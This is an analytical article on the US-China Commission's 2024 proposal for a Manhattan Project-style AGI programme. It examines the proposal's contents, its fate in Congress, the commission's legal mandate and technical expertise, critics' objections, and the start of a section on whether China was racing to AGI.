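# The US-China Commission's 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, and the objections to its mandate and expertise

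## What did the commission recommend, and what came of it?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a small advisory body that Congress created in October 2000 to report on how trade and economic relations with China affect American national security. The first key recommendation in its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The commission is better known for its work on tariffs, export controls and Taiwan, and much of the argument about the proposal since has concerned that background.

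The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate each choose three of the commission's twelve members, so neither party controls the appointments. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a staff of nineteen. The members hold hearings, receive briefings (some classified), pay for outside research and report to Congress every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) describes commissions of this type as independent bodies that give advice, study particular problems and recommend policy changes. The commission cannot direct an agency or fund a programme, and its recommendations have no effect until Congress legislates or the president acts on existing authority.

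The 2024 report contained 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as "of particular significance". The AGI recommendation is listed first among the ten, though the commission did not say that it ordered them by importance. Most of the others concern trade. The second would end the exemption that lets packages worth less than $800 enter the United States duty free, and the ninth would repeal China's permanent normal trade relations. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report and submit it to Congress. Because they voted on the report as a whole, the result shows that none of them opposed the AGI proposal strongly enough to reject the report, but not that all twelve supported the proposal.

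### What the recommendation contains

The commission mainly asks Congress to "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher standard than matching a human. It also makes two specific requests to Congress, one about contracts and money and the other about priority in supply.

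The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it from 1942, at a cost of about two billion dollars then. Government laboratories designed the weapons, while contractors such as DuPont built and operated much of the plant. A reader might therefore take the comparison to imply secrecy, military command and state ownership of the result, or only large spending and heavy use of contractors. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, had the contractors in mind. He told Axios in February 2025 that the proposed programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and he described both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as contracts with industry to reach a set objective.

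The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, and an agency usually needs special permission to commit to purchases further ahead. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a company has more reason to build one if the government has already promised to buy what it will produce. Under this arrangement, the companies would continue to build the systems, and the government would become a very large and dependable customer.

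The request about supply concerns the "DX rating", the highest priority the United States government can give a defence order. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the government move its orders ahead of those of other customers. A supplier must fill orders rated DO before unrated commercial orders, and orders rated DX before both. It must also pass the rating down to its own suppliers, so that the priority reaches the makers of parts and materials. For example, a chipmaker that has promised its next batch to a commercial cloud company and then receives a DX-rated order for the same chips must fill the DX order first if it cannot meet both delivery dates.

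The Defense Department reserves this rating for a small number of programmes of the highest national priority. The commission asked the defence secretary to give it to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" but did not list the items, and the phrase could cover chips, servers, transformers and cooling equipment. This breadth is a practical problem because a priority rating works by putting one buyer ahead of another. If most orders for AI equipment carried the same rating, it would do little to help the AGI project against other AI projects, though it would still delay buyers in other industries.

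### What the commission left open

The recommendation names no budget, lead agency or timetable, and it mentions the defence secretary only as the official who would assign the rating. It sets no test for whether the United States has "acquired" AGI and doesn't specify who would own or control the resulting system. The commission also attached no safety conditions, such as testing before use, protection against theft, or grounds for stopping. Tong's Reuters story on the report's release, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission stressed partnership between government and industry but gave no specific investment strategy.

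The AGI proposal would probably cost by far the most of the commission's ten recommendations, yet it is among the least developed. Kuiken said of the missing details, "We sort of left that to the executive branch," and an advisory body may reasonably do so. But other recommendations are much more exact. The tenth would give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to assess whether American agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war, and it lists the stockpiles and industries the assessment should cover. The fourth, on export controls, names the departments that should sit on a new task force and the official who should oversee it.

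Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of such a system. Kuiken accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said that the country would have to confront them. His main answer was that he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government, which doesn't address how anyone would keep it under control. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said in the same interview that the absence of regulation did not concern him at that point, and that he would be more concerned about complacency while China "surged ahead".

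The idea of a government AGI project was already circulating. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have such a project in some form by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies. Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner when he told Axios how he had presented the proposal to his colleagues.

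### What Congress and the executive branch did

As far as the public record shows, Congress had neither created nor funded the programme two years later. In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up once Congress finished its budget bill. Later measures adopted some of the commission's ideas but not its central aim.

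The Trump administration, which took office two months after the report appeared, left the building of frontier models to private companies. To help them, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for lighter regulation and faster permits for data centres and power supply. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, had told Tong that simpler permitting for data centres might be one way for government and industry to speed up AI together. A Senate subcommittee examined the plan in September 2025, in a hearing printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). The Defense Department also announced contracts in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These were "contract vehicles with AI companies", but they paid for adapting advanced AI to military work, and their combined ceiling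 of $800 million is small compared with what the companies themselves were spending.

The federal program closest in name to the commission's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models into a single platform, and to use it on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. But Genesis is meant to apply AI to science, and the order does not make acquiring AGI its goal. Genesis is more complete than the commission's proposal in one respect, since the order puts a named department in charge and sets deadlines for each stage.

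Congress did write AGI into law a few weeks later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the Defense Department to form a steering committee on the future of AI, which is to study where advanced systems, including AGI, are heading and draft policy on how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern them. The act therefore addresses governance, which the commission had left out, but it does not include a programme to build AGI, multiyear purchasing from AI companies or a DX rating.

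Other recommendations from the 2024 list fared better. The president suspended the duty-free exemption for small packages in 2025, and Congress voted to repeal it from 2027. The same defence act that set up the steering committee also gave the government statutory power to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, which is close to the commission's seventh key recommendation. Both ideas had backers well before 2024, so the commission cannot take sole credit for either. Still, the contrast suggests that Congress was willing to act on the commission's subjects when the measure was familiar and the drafting was far along, neither of which was true of the AGI programme.

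By the autumn of 2026 the debate in Washington had turned towards slowing AI development. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, and that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on voluntary safety measures for frontier models. Two years after the commission proposed a national programme, private developers still owned and controlled the technology, and the president was negotiating with them over it.

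### The commission's later reports

The commission did not publicly repeat the recommendation a year later. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 entries, and none of the published ones calls for an AGI programme. Its AI proposals were narrower. The commission asked for technology to track exported chips, and for a rule under which Chinese customers could rent certain advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them. It also proposed a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. Turnover does not explain the shift, since eight of the twelve 2024 commissioners, including Kuiken, were still serving.

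In its eighth recommendation of 2025, the commission refers Congress to a classified annex on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", and USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists the same item second among the ten key recommendations. The item could concern AGI, chips or something else, so anyone without access to the annex can say only that the commission dropped the proposal from its public list.

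The style of the AGI recommendation carried over to the 2025 report, which proposed that the United States adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. The commission again argued from the advantage of being first, and said that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes. The quantum proposal was much more detailed than the AGI one. It named three fields in which the United States should lead (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science), specified the laboratories and the software institute that Congress should fund, and set a date.

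In 2026 the commission turned to how AI spreads through an economy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March, still gives the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary, but it argues that China can gain an advantage even without the most advanced chips, by using open AI models in its factories and collecting the resulting data. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". By then Schriver was chair, and Kuiken, who had first proposed the AGI programme, was vice chair.

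The 2026 report makes 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are free to download) in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports the commission's finding that export controls are keeping China's military behind. Neither article mentions an AGI programme. These news summaries do not cover all 30 recommendations, but a reporter would probably have mentioned a renewed call for a Manhattan Project.

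Critics of the 2024 recommendation argue that a commission set up to study trade and security relations with China was the wrong body to propose an American AI programme. They also say that it had heard too little technical testimony to understand what it was proposing. Finally, they dispute the commissioners' main reason for haste, that China was racing to AGI.

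## Was the recommendation within the commission's legal mandate?

The recommendation was probably within the commission's mandate, although the commission had to read that mandate broadly. A critic can think the commission was the wrong body to propose an AGI programme without thinking that the law forbade the proposal, and no critic appears to have made the legal case in print. The narrow reading of the mandate given here is therefore a reconstruction from the statute.

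### What Congress asked the commission to do

Section 7002 of title 22 of the United States Code sets out the duties of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose *Charter* reproduces the section in full. The commission's purpose is to monitor, investigate and report on "the national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship" with China. Every year it must analyse how the trade balance, financial transactions and technology transfers between the two countries affect American security.

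Each annual report must also contain, "at a minimum", a full discussion of eleven subjects, lettered (A) to (K). About half of them are economic:

- (B) the movement of American production, technology and research facilities to China, and whether American export controls are adequate
- (D) investment in both directions
- (G) China's budget and its management of its currency
- (I) China's compliance with its trade commitments and other agreements
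- (K) the safety of food, drugs and other imports from China

The others cover weapons proliferation (A), China's need for energy and raw materials (C), its military plans and modernisation (E), its cyber operations (F), its relations with other countries (H) and its restrictions on speech (J). None of the eleven mentions AI, and none concerns research policy inside the United States.

Clause (c)(3) requires the commission to recommend action by Congress, the president or both. It gives one example, invoking Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a country set aside its trade commitments to protect its essential security. The words "as a result of any adverse impact" on American national security interests come directly after the example, so they might qualify only the example or every recommendation. The comma before them favours applying them to every recommendation,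 and the narrow reading of the mandate depends on that.

### The narrow and broad readings

On the narrow reading, the purpose clause governs everything that follows it. A programme to build AGI in American data centres involves no trade with China, no investment between the two countries and no transfer of technology, and the AGI recommendation never mentions China. Where Congress referred to American action in the eleven subjects, it mostly meant enforcing American trade rules and export controls or trying to change China's behaviour, for example by persuading it to stop spreading weapons.

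On this reading, clause (c)(3) requires the commission to find a harm in the relationship with China and then propose something that would reduce it. In 2024 the commission reported one such harm in AI, a heightened risk that advanced computing power located outside China would "leak" to Chinese users through the cloud. That is a matter of technology transfer and clearly within the mandate, but an AGI programme would not prevent it.

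The broad reading relies on the words "at a minimum", which allow the commission to cover more than the eleven listed subjects. It also relies on subject (E), which requires the commission to discuss China's military modernisation and its implications for American security. The 2024 report linked Chinese AI to military uses such as autonomous vehicles and battlefield decision-making. If the commission may warn Congress that Chinese AI threatens the American military position, it would be odd to forbid it from recommending that the United States improve its own AI. Clause (c)(3) does not limit the kind of action, and the word "including" marks the trade measure as an example. Subject (H) offers weaker support because the "technological" relations it mentions are China's relations with other countries.

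The commission's leaders took a broad view of its mandate, or at least saw no conflict with it. In the letter accompanying the 2024 report, Robin Cleveland, then chairman, and Reva Price, then vice chair, told Congress that the report "responds to our mandate" and covers the areas Congress had identified. This is weak evidence, because a body's own assurance cannot settle the limits of its powers. The letter is also about the report as a whole and does not discuss the AGI recommendation.

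The broad reading fits the statute better. Congress required the commission to study military doctrine and censorship, so it cannot have meant to confine the commission to flows of goods and money. But the broad reading has no obvious limit. Schools, taxes and shipyards all affect how the United States fares against China, and if that were enough, the purpose clause would exclude almost nothing. Under a more workable test, a measure would fall within the mandate if the commission traced the need for it to China's conduct or to the relationship between the two countries.

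### How other recommendations compare

The recommendation to end the duty-free exemption for small packages falls within the commission's mandate under any interpretation, because the packages are imports and the commission found that some Chinese sellers use the exemption to avoid tariffs and inspection.

The biotechnology recommendation has two parts. The first would require prior approval for Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States, which is a matter of foreign investment. In the second, the commission asked Congress to support large federal investments in American biotechnology "at every level of the technology development cycle and supply chain". This spending is as domestic as the AGI programme, but the commission connected it to trade by finding that Chinese companies had become integral to the supply chains for developing and making American drugs.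 Federal investment could reduce that dependence.

The connection is looser for quantum technology. The commission again wanted federal investment from basic research to market. It also wanted the government to "vertically integrate" in the field, which means taking part in every stage from components to finished products. A planned supply-chain roadmap would coordinate this work with the screening of inbound and outbound investment, so that American money and research did not help China. But the commission argued for the spending on the grounds of competition, and did not report that the United States depended on Chinese quantum technology. It described the United States as ahead in quantum computing and sensing, and said some experts considered China ahead in quantum communications.

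A recommendation on space is even more loosely tied to the commission's mandate. The commission asked Congress to "recommit to space as an area of strategic competition" and to review whether changes in regulation would help American space companies innovate faster. The recommendation falls under the chapter on China's military, and none of it concerns trade. The commission made another recommendation of this kind in 2025 with its "Quantum First" goal, which included a list of American laboratories to fund.

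A strict version of the narrow reading would therefore rule out much of the commission's technology advice along with the AGI proposal. Anyone who relies on that reading has to accept this or explain why AGI is different. Of these measures, the AGI programme has the weakest stated connection to the relationship with China, since neither the contracting authority nor the DX rating would involve a Chinese company, product or investor. That makes it the domestic recommendation most open to the objection, but it is hard to find a basis in the statute for excluding it while allowing the others.

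### Earlier limits and disputes

Congress has changed its mind about how broad the commission's work should be. The original statute of 2000 required the commission to cover ten subjects, the last of which was an overall assessment of the security challenges that China presented. When the first annual report appeared in July 2002, Senator Robert Byrd, a Democrat and one of the commission's founders in Congress, welcomed it as a "broad-ranging analysis" (Byrd 2002, *U.S.-China Security Review Commission Annual Report*).

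Seven months later Congress told the commission to focus on nine areas "in lieu of any other areas of work or study". This 2003 law, whose text is included in an older charter from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, does not look like a punishment, because Congress also gave the commission $1.8 million and added "Economic and" to its name. A stricter law in November 2005 required the commission to investigate and report "exclusively" on eight areas, which are listed in the commission's *Overview*.

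In December 2014 Congress replaced the original ten subjects with the present eleven and kept the words "at a minimum". It may not have repealed the earlier limits, since the notes to the Code, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, still print the 2003 limit, cite the 2005 one, and record no repeal of either. The narrow reading would be much stronger if the commission were still confined "exclusively" to the eight areas, but it probably is not. The 2014 list includes cyber operations and product safety, which were not among those areas, so the commission could not obey both laws. Courts generally follow the later of two conflicting statutes.

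The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission once took something close to the narrow view of its mandate. In its *2004 Report to Congress*, it wrote that American competitiveness would require better education and infrastructure, and tax rules that encouraged research at home, but that, "given our mandate", it had concentrated on the more specific economic challenges of China. Yet in the same report it asked Congress to order a "coordinated, comprehensive national policy and strategy" for keeping American leadership in science and technology. Commissioner Patrick Mulloy defended this request in *Additional Views of Commissioner Patrick A. Mulloy*, arguing that such a strategy should cover science education, infrastructure and more funding for "possible breakthrough technologies".

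In 2004, with the 2003 limit in force, the commission was already recommending domestic technology policy as a response to China. The precedent is not exact, because the commission asked the administration to write a strategy in 2004 but chose the technology itself in 2024.

Dissenting commissioners and outside critics in those years mostly complained about bias. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official who at the time led a pro-trade business group, cast the only vote against the 2002 report. *The Continuing U.S. Debate over China Policy* quotes his objection that it "fails to present a fair and objective analysis". The trade journalist Greg Rushford, in *In Search of an Enemy* (2002), described the commission as protectionist and its members as mostly hardliners whom Congress had picked for their hostility to China. Neither man argued that the commission had exceeded its statute.

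Reinsch came nearer to that complaint in 2004. In a statement printed after Mulloy's, he said he would sign the new report partly because it was "more focused on matters within the Commission's purview". He evidently thought the commission had gone outside its purview in 2002, but he did not say where. The two recommendations he criticized in 2004 concerned sanctions and foreign companies that sell weapons technology to China, and he did not mention the technology strategy.

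### What exceeding the mandate would mean

Nobody has to follow the commission's advice, so a court has nothing to strike down, as it would if a regulator issued a rule beyond its powers. Congress doesn't need a recommendation before it legislates, and a law creating an AGI programme would be just as valid if the idea had come from a lobbyist. If the commission exceeds its mandate, the remedy lies with Congress, which can rewrite the mandate, as it did in 2003, 2005 and 2014, or change the commission's budget or members.

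The mandate matters more for how much weight the advice deserves. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described the annual report as a "roadmap for Congress". The report presumably has much of that standing because Congress set up the commission to study China on its behalf. Legislators can reasonably rely on the commission for advice on tariffs or Chinese investment. It has no comparable claim to authority on how the United States should organise its own AI research, so they would do better to treat its proposal on that subject as the opinion of twelve well-informed people.

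Before choosing commissioners, congressional leaders must consult senior members of the armed services committees and of the committees that handle tax and trade. They do not have to consult the committees on science, commerce or energy, which would normally have a large say in a national AI programme. Those committees therefore have less reason to see the commission as answerable to them, which gives them more reason to ask what evidence it had for its advice.

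## Did the commission have the testimony and expertise to make it?

The commission knew a great deal about China and a fair amount about the AI industry, but its 2024 report cites no testimony on whether the United States could build AGI or how a government programme would bring it closer. The commission's statute did not require such testimony, since it makes hearings optional. It also requires members to have expertise in national security and US-China relations, but not technical knowledge. Still, the thin record on AGI gives Congress less reason to rely on the commission's advice.

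### The hearing of February 2024

The commission held six public hearings in 2024 and heard 59 witnesses. Most of the hearings covered subjects that had little to do with AI, namely consumer products, the Middle East, stockpiling for war, China's plans for keeping American forces out of a conflict in Asia, and economic strategy towards China. The AGI recommendation belongs to the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which lists as its sources only one hearing, held on 1 February 2024, along with "consultations with experts" and open-source research.

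The USCC's agenda, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists three 90-minute panels with three witnesses each.

| Panel | Witness | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of Chinese information technology in the United States | Nazak Nikakhtar | Partner, Wiley Rein (law firm) | Trade and security law |
| | Ivan Tsarynny | Chief executive, Feroot Security | Web security |
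| | Jack Corrigan | Senior research analyst, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Technology policy |
| China's military use of AI and quantum technology | Jacob Stokes | Senior fellow, Center for a New American Security | Chinese security policy |
| | Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga | Policy researcher, RAND | Chinese military |
| | Edward Parker | Physical scientist, RAND | Quantum technology |
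| China's commercial progress in emerging technologies | Ngor Luong | Senior research analyst, CSET | Chinese technology investment |
| | Michelle Rozo | Vice chair, National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Biotechnology |
| | Jeffrey Nadaner | Senior vice president of government relations, Govini (defence software) | Defence industry |

None of the nine worked for a company that develops frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) or held a post in AI engineering. Several, however, studied AI policy. Luong had co-written a study of American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Stokes and Beauchamp-Mustafaga sat on the panel about AI in the Chinese military.

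In the chapter, the commission cited Luong on the growth of Chinese research spending, which rose 10 percent in 2022, and Parker on how foreign customers can use quantum computers through the cloud without buying hardware. These points help explain how China pays for technology or gets access to it, but not whether AGI is within reach.

The two commissioners who chaired the hearing spoke about technology in broad terms. Jacob Helberg compared AI to "a factory for intelligence", a system able to "solve any puzzle", and said that technological dominance should be America's "north star". His remarks were close in spirit to the later recommendation. Michael Wessel discussed drugs, batteries and network equipment, and said the commission was "only scratching the surface" on technology.

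Freelance journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentions AGI only in its recommendation to build it. So if any witness discussed AGI, the commission did not use that testimony to support its proposal.

Congress needed evidence about what was holding AGI back, which this hearing was not designed to produce. The commission asked for money, long contracts and priority in supply. These would help if the obstacle was a shortage of chips, electricity and data centres, but much less if researchers still lacked an important idea. People in the field disagreed in 2024 about which was true, and a single panel of them could have explained the disagreement to the commissioners.

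### Where the idea came from

Michael Kuiken, who proposed the programme to his colleagues, was probably not yet a commissioner at the time of the February hearing. USCC's transcript lists seven members, and Kuiken and four others of the twelve who later approved the report are not among them. All five could have read the transcript afterwards, but the order of events suggests that the idea came from a commissioner rather than a witness.

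Kuiken, a former Senate aide, recalled to Axios the argument that China might surprise the United States with its progress. That is a judgement about strategy and intelligence, and it doesn't depend on how AI works. Relying on it isn't improper, because congressional leaders choose commissioners for their judgement, not merely to collate testimony. But when a commissioner persuades colleagues in private, outsiders have very little to check, whereas a witness submits a written statement and answers questions in public.

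Helberg's job advising Palantir's chief executive gave him a possible interest in the outcome. The company sells data and AI software to the military and intelligence agencies and could have competed for the proposed contracts. The job also gave him a view of the industry that few other commissioners had, and Wessel praised his "deep knowledge" of technology at the hearing. Helberg did not originate the recommendation, and nothing in the public record shows that he shaped it for Palantir's benefit.

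The commissioners could reply that the hearing was only one of their sources. They received classified and unclassified briefings from government agencies, foreign officials and outside experts, and they submitted a classified annex with the report. Members also made official trips that year to Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands. In their letter to Congress, the commission's leaders listed some of the briefing topics, including Europe's views on China, Hong Kong's new security law, Taiwan's priorities and China's overhead surveillance. None of the listed topics concerns AI, although the list is not meant to be complete.

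This reply has some merit, because the public cannot see the annex and does not know which experts the staff consulted. The commissioners could well have learned something about Chinese AI programmes from a secret briefing. A briefing is less likely to have given them evidence that AGI was achievable, since private companies were doing the most advanced work and the government depended on them for much of what it knew. The "consultations with experts" are a more plausible source of such evidence, and the commission could have strengthened its case by naming the experts or summarising their advice.

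The staff titles do not suggest a technical team either. The commission assigned every policy analyst to "Economics and Trade" or to "Security and Foreign Affairs". But a trade analyst can learn a lot about AI, so the text of the chapter is better evidence of what the staff knew.

### Errors in the technology chapter

Lovely argued that the drafters were "a bit out of their depths" on AI and listed their mistakes. His quotations are accurate, but some of the mistakes are more serious than others.

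The best-known error is a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed; OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 with a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely says the report uses the wrong name more than once. It appears once in the chapter's comparison of American and Chinese AI, in a passage on how the launch surprised China's AI industry. The error does not affect the point of that passage.

He also objected that the drafters confuse ChatGPT, an interface, with the models behind it. The objection is fair but minor, because newspapers and companies used the name just as loosely, and the chapter elsewhere correctly calls GPT-4 a model.

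In a passage on open models, the commission wrote that "OpenAI, a closed model, cut off China's access to its services". OpenAI is a company, not a model. Its main models are closed, which means that users reach them through OpenAI's own service and cannot download them. The argument still holds despite the mistake, because a company can refuse Chinese customers access to a closed model but cannot take back an open one that they have already downloaded.

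The worst sentence in the list is the claim that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". Such models actually produce text or images from patterns learned in their training data. Lovely thought the sentence was a garbled paraphrase of a definition from the consulting firm McKinsey. A reviewer with a basic knowledge of the subject should have caught the error.

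The chapter also contains slips unrelated to AI. It lists 33, 28 and 22 data-centre zones run abroad by three Chinese cloud companies, but gives the total as 81 instead of 83.

Much of the chapter is nonetheless competent. The commission explains how Nvidia's CUDA software ties developers to its chips, and how Huawei is trying to build a rival combination of chips and software. It reports a CSET analysis that found a new Huawei chip had improved less than the company advertised. It also cites three AI scholars for the point that a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) is not necessarily better. But the AGI recommendation depends on AI models, and the commission was evidently much weaker on those than on chips, cloud computing and industrial policy, which are close to its usual work on trade.

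A commenter who answered Lovely online thought the list of errors was irrelevant or even harmful, arguing that someone can understand very few of the details and still see that AGI would matter enormously if it arrived. Lovely replied that these were basic factual errors more than technical ones, and that they showed a sloppiness that should affect how seriously people took the report. He said it was not too much to ask for someone who knew there was no ChatGPT-3 to read a draft.

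Lovely and the commenter were partly arguing about different things. The commenter is right that the importance of AGI does not depend on product names, and a list of errors cannot refute the recommendation. But the commission also told Congress how to get AGI, and that advice does depend on technical detail. Lovely has the stronger argument on this narrower point, because the errors suggest that nobody with a working knowledge of AI models checked the pages supporting the commission's most ambitious proposal.

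### The definition of AGI

Lovely's most important criticism is that the recommendation defines AGI in two ways, first as systems at least as good as people and then as systems that "surpass" the sharpest minds. He asked which the commission meant, and concluded that it was unclear what achieving the goal would involve.

The two halves are compatible, but the second makes the first redundant, because any system that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task is also better than people in every domain. The second half also turns the goal into what researchers usually call superintelligence, which is not how people "generally" define AGI. If the programme built a system that could do every kind of mental work as well as a competent professional, it would have succeeded under the first half. To meet the second, it would still have to produce a better physicist than any living physicist and a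 better novelist than any novelist. The two goals could be years and a great deal of money apart, so an official writing a contract would need to know which one the government was paying for.

The original wording is also in some doubt. A week after the release, the Washington Times (2024) quoted the commission as writing that AGI "would usurp the sharpest human minds". Burgan, a reporter for the technology news site MeriTalk, quoted the same verb. The commission's posted text has "surpass" in both the executive summary and the chapter. Two reporters are unlikely to have made the same odd mistake separately, so the commission probably corrected the verb after the first copies went out, or released more than one version. "Usurp" would have been the wrong word, since it means to seize somebody's place, but changing it did not resolve the conflict between the two standards.

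### Whether money can produce AGI

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, argued in *Laughable Madness* that the commission had misunderstood how science leads to inventions. The Manhattan Project's funding could produce a bomb because physicists already had a tested theory of the atom. He wrote that no comparable theory of intelligence exists, and that without one a Manhattan Project for AGI "will never work". He compared AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had impressive tools but no theory of matter, and so could not have known that their attempts to make gold were hopeless.

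In his view, artificial neural networks are based on a crude 1943 model of the brain and work very differently from real brains. They turn input into output without anything he would call thought, and they stop learning once they leave the laboratory. He predicted that a crash programme would produce only a "linear and disappointing continuation" of the AI of 2024, and that it would draw other countries into the same wasteful effort.

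Later results have counted against the prediction. By December 2026, neural networks had solved famous open math problems and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers achieved this largely by enlarging and refining the methods Thórisson had dismissed, still without an agreed theory of intelligence. His description of a system that goes from input to output in a single step was already going out of date when he wrote. The Washington Times noted that in September 2024 OpenAI had released models it described as capable of "reasoning". Such models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

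The general principle behind the objection is also doubtful, because a technology can advance well before anyone has a theory of it. Engineers built useful steam engines for about a century before anyone worked out the thermodynamics. Alchemy failed because chemical methods cannot turn one element into another, and Thórisson did not show that AGI faces a similar barrier.

A weaker version of his argument is easier to defend. Physicists in the 1940s could estimate how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need, but nobody in 2024 could calculate how much computing power AGI would need, or be sure that computing power was enough. The government would have been funding a goal whose cost was unknown. Recent progress has made that bet look much more reasonable, but the commission did not have this evidence when it wrote, and it gave Congress no estimate of the odds of success. Private companies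 made this progress without the programme, so it supports the commission's optimism about AGI more than its case for a government project.

The specialists Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that American leadership in AGI was vital, but they considered the Manhattan Project too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme because it drew on the whole of society. Kuiken had treated the two programmes as alike, and a hearing on the design of the AGI programme would have brought out the difference.

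### A commission with more expertise

Congress had tried another way of getting such advice in 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They worked only on AI for about two years. According to NSCAI's 2021 *Final Report*, government departments lent the commission civilian and military staff and spent long hours explaining their missions to it.

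The NSCAI also wanted a great deal of public money, but it gave figures and dates. VentureBeat reported that the members recommended doubling spending on AI research until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also proposed green cards for everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university. The AGI recommendation gave Congress nothing similarly specific to debate.

This expertise came with a conflict of interest. Critics complained that people with a stake in AI and cloud companies were advising the government to buy more AI, and Schmidt was an investor in the industry. The China commission as a whole had weaker ties to technology companies, which spared it some of this criticism but left it with less knowledge of its own. It could have made up the difference through hearings, where witnesses from AI companies can explain the technology without voting on the recommendation.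 It could also have invited sceptics such as Thórisson to answer the companies' claims.

### Testimony in 2025 and 2026

The commission has taken more evidence on AI since then, most of it about China's industry. Kuiken and Randall Schriver co-chaired its first hearing after the report, on 6 February 2025. Before the witnesses spoke, Schriver (2025) restated the commission's position in *Commissioner Schriver Opening Statement*. He described the competition for "human-like artificial general intelligence" as fierce and said that the first country to deploy such technologies would often gain a significant advantage.

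The witnesses again came mainly from outside AI development. The first panel in USCC's *Made in China 2025* (2025) consisted of a Stanford bioengineer, an aviation consultant and a China specialist from the Jamestown Foundation. The second included speakers from a business intelligence company and a consultancy, according to the broadcaster NTD. The commission also heard from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the NSCAI closed. *David Lin Testimony* (Lin, 2025) presented the think tank's comparison of the United States and China in twelve technologies, drawn from six "battleground" sectors that included AI. The think tank offered relevant expertise on which country was ahead, but not on how to build AGI.

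The commission's events in 2026 dealt more directly with the technology. USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026) lists a trade adviser and the chief executive of a technology start-up on the first panel of a 30 April hearing about China's data strategy. NTD's *US–China Economic and Security Review Commission Holds Hearing on Beijing's Data Strategy* (2026) also names Andrew Lohn, a researcher known for his work on AI and cybersecurity. A public event on 4 June was entirely about AI. The Federal Register notice (2026) describes two roundtables, one on China's attempt to make everything from chipmaking equipment to data centres itself, and the other on both countries' efforts to innovate at the cutting edge.

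Three weeks later the commission published a glossary of AI terms, which it announced in *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). Such a glossary would have helped the drafters in 2024.

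## Is China racing to AGI, and would that justify the programme?

Public evidence does not show that the Chinese government was racing to AGI when the commission made its proposal. By late 2026, most of the evidence still suggested that its goal was instead to spread AI through the economy. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, and the government wants them to keep up with their American rivals. But even a Chinese race would not justify the programme unless the commission could also show that coming second would do lasting harm and that a government project would leave the United States safer.

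### Helberg's claim

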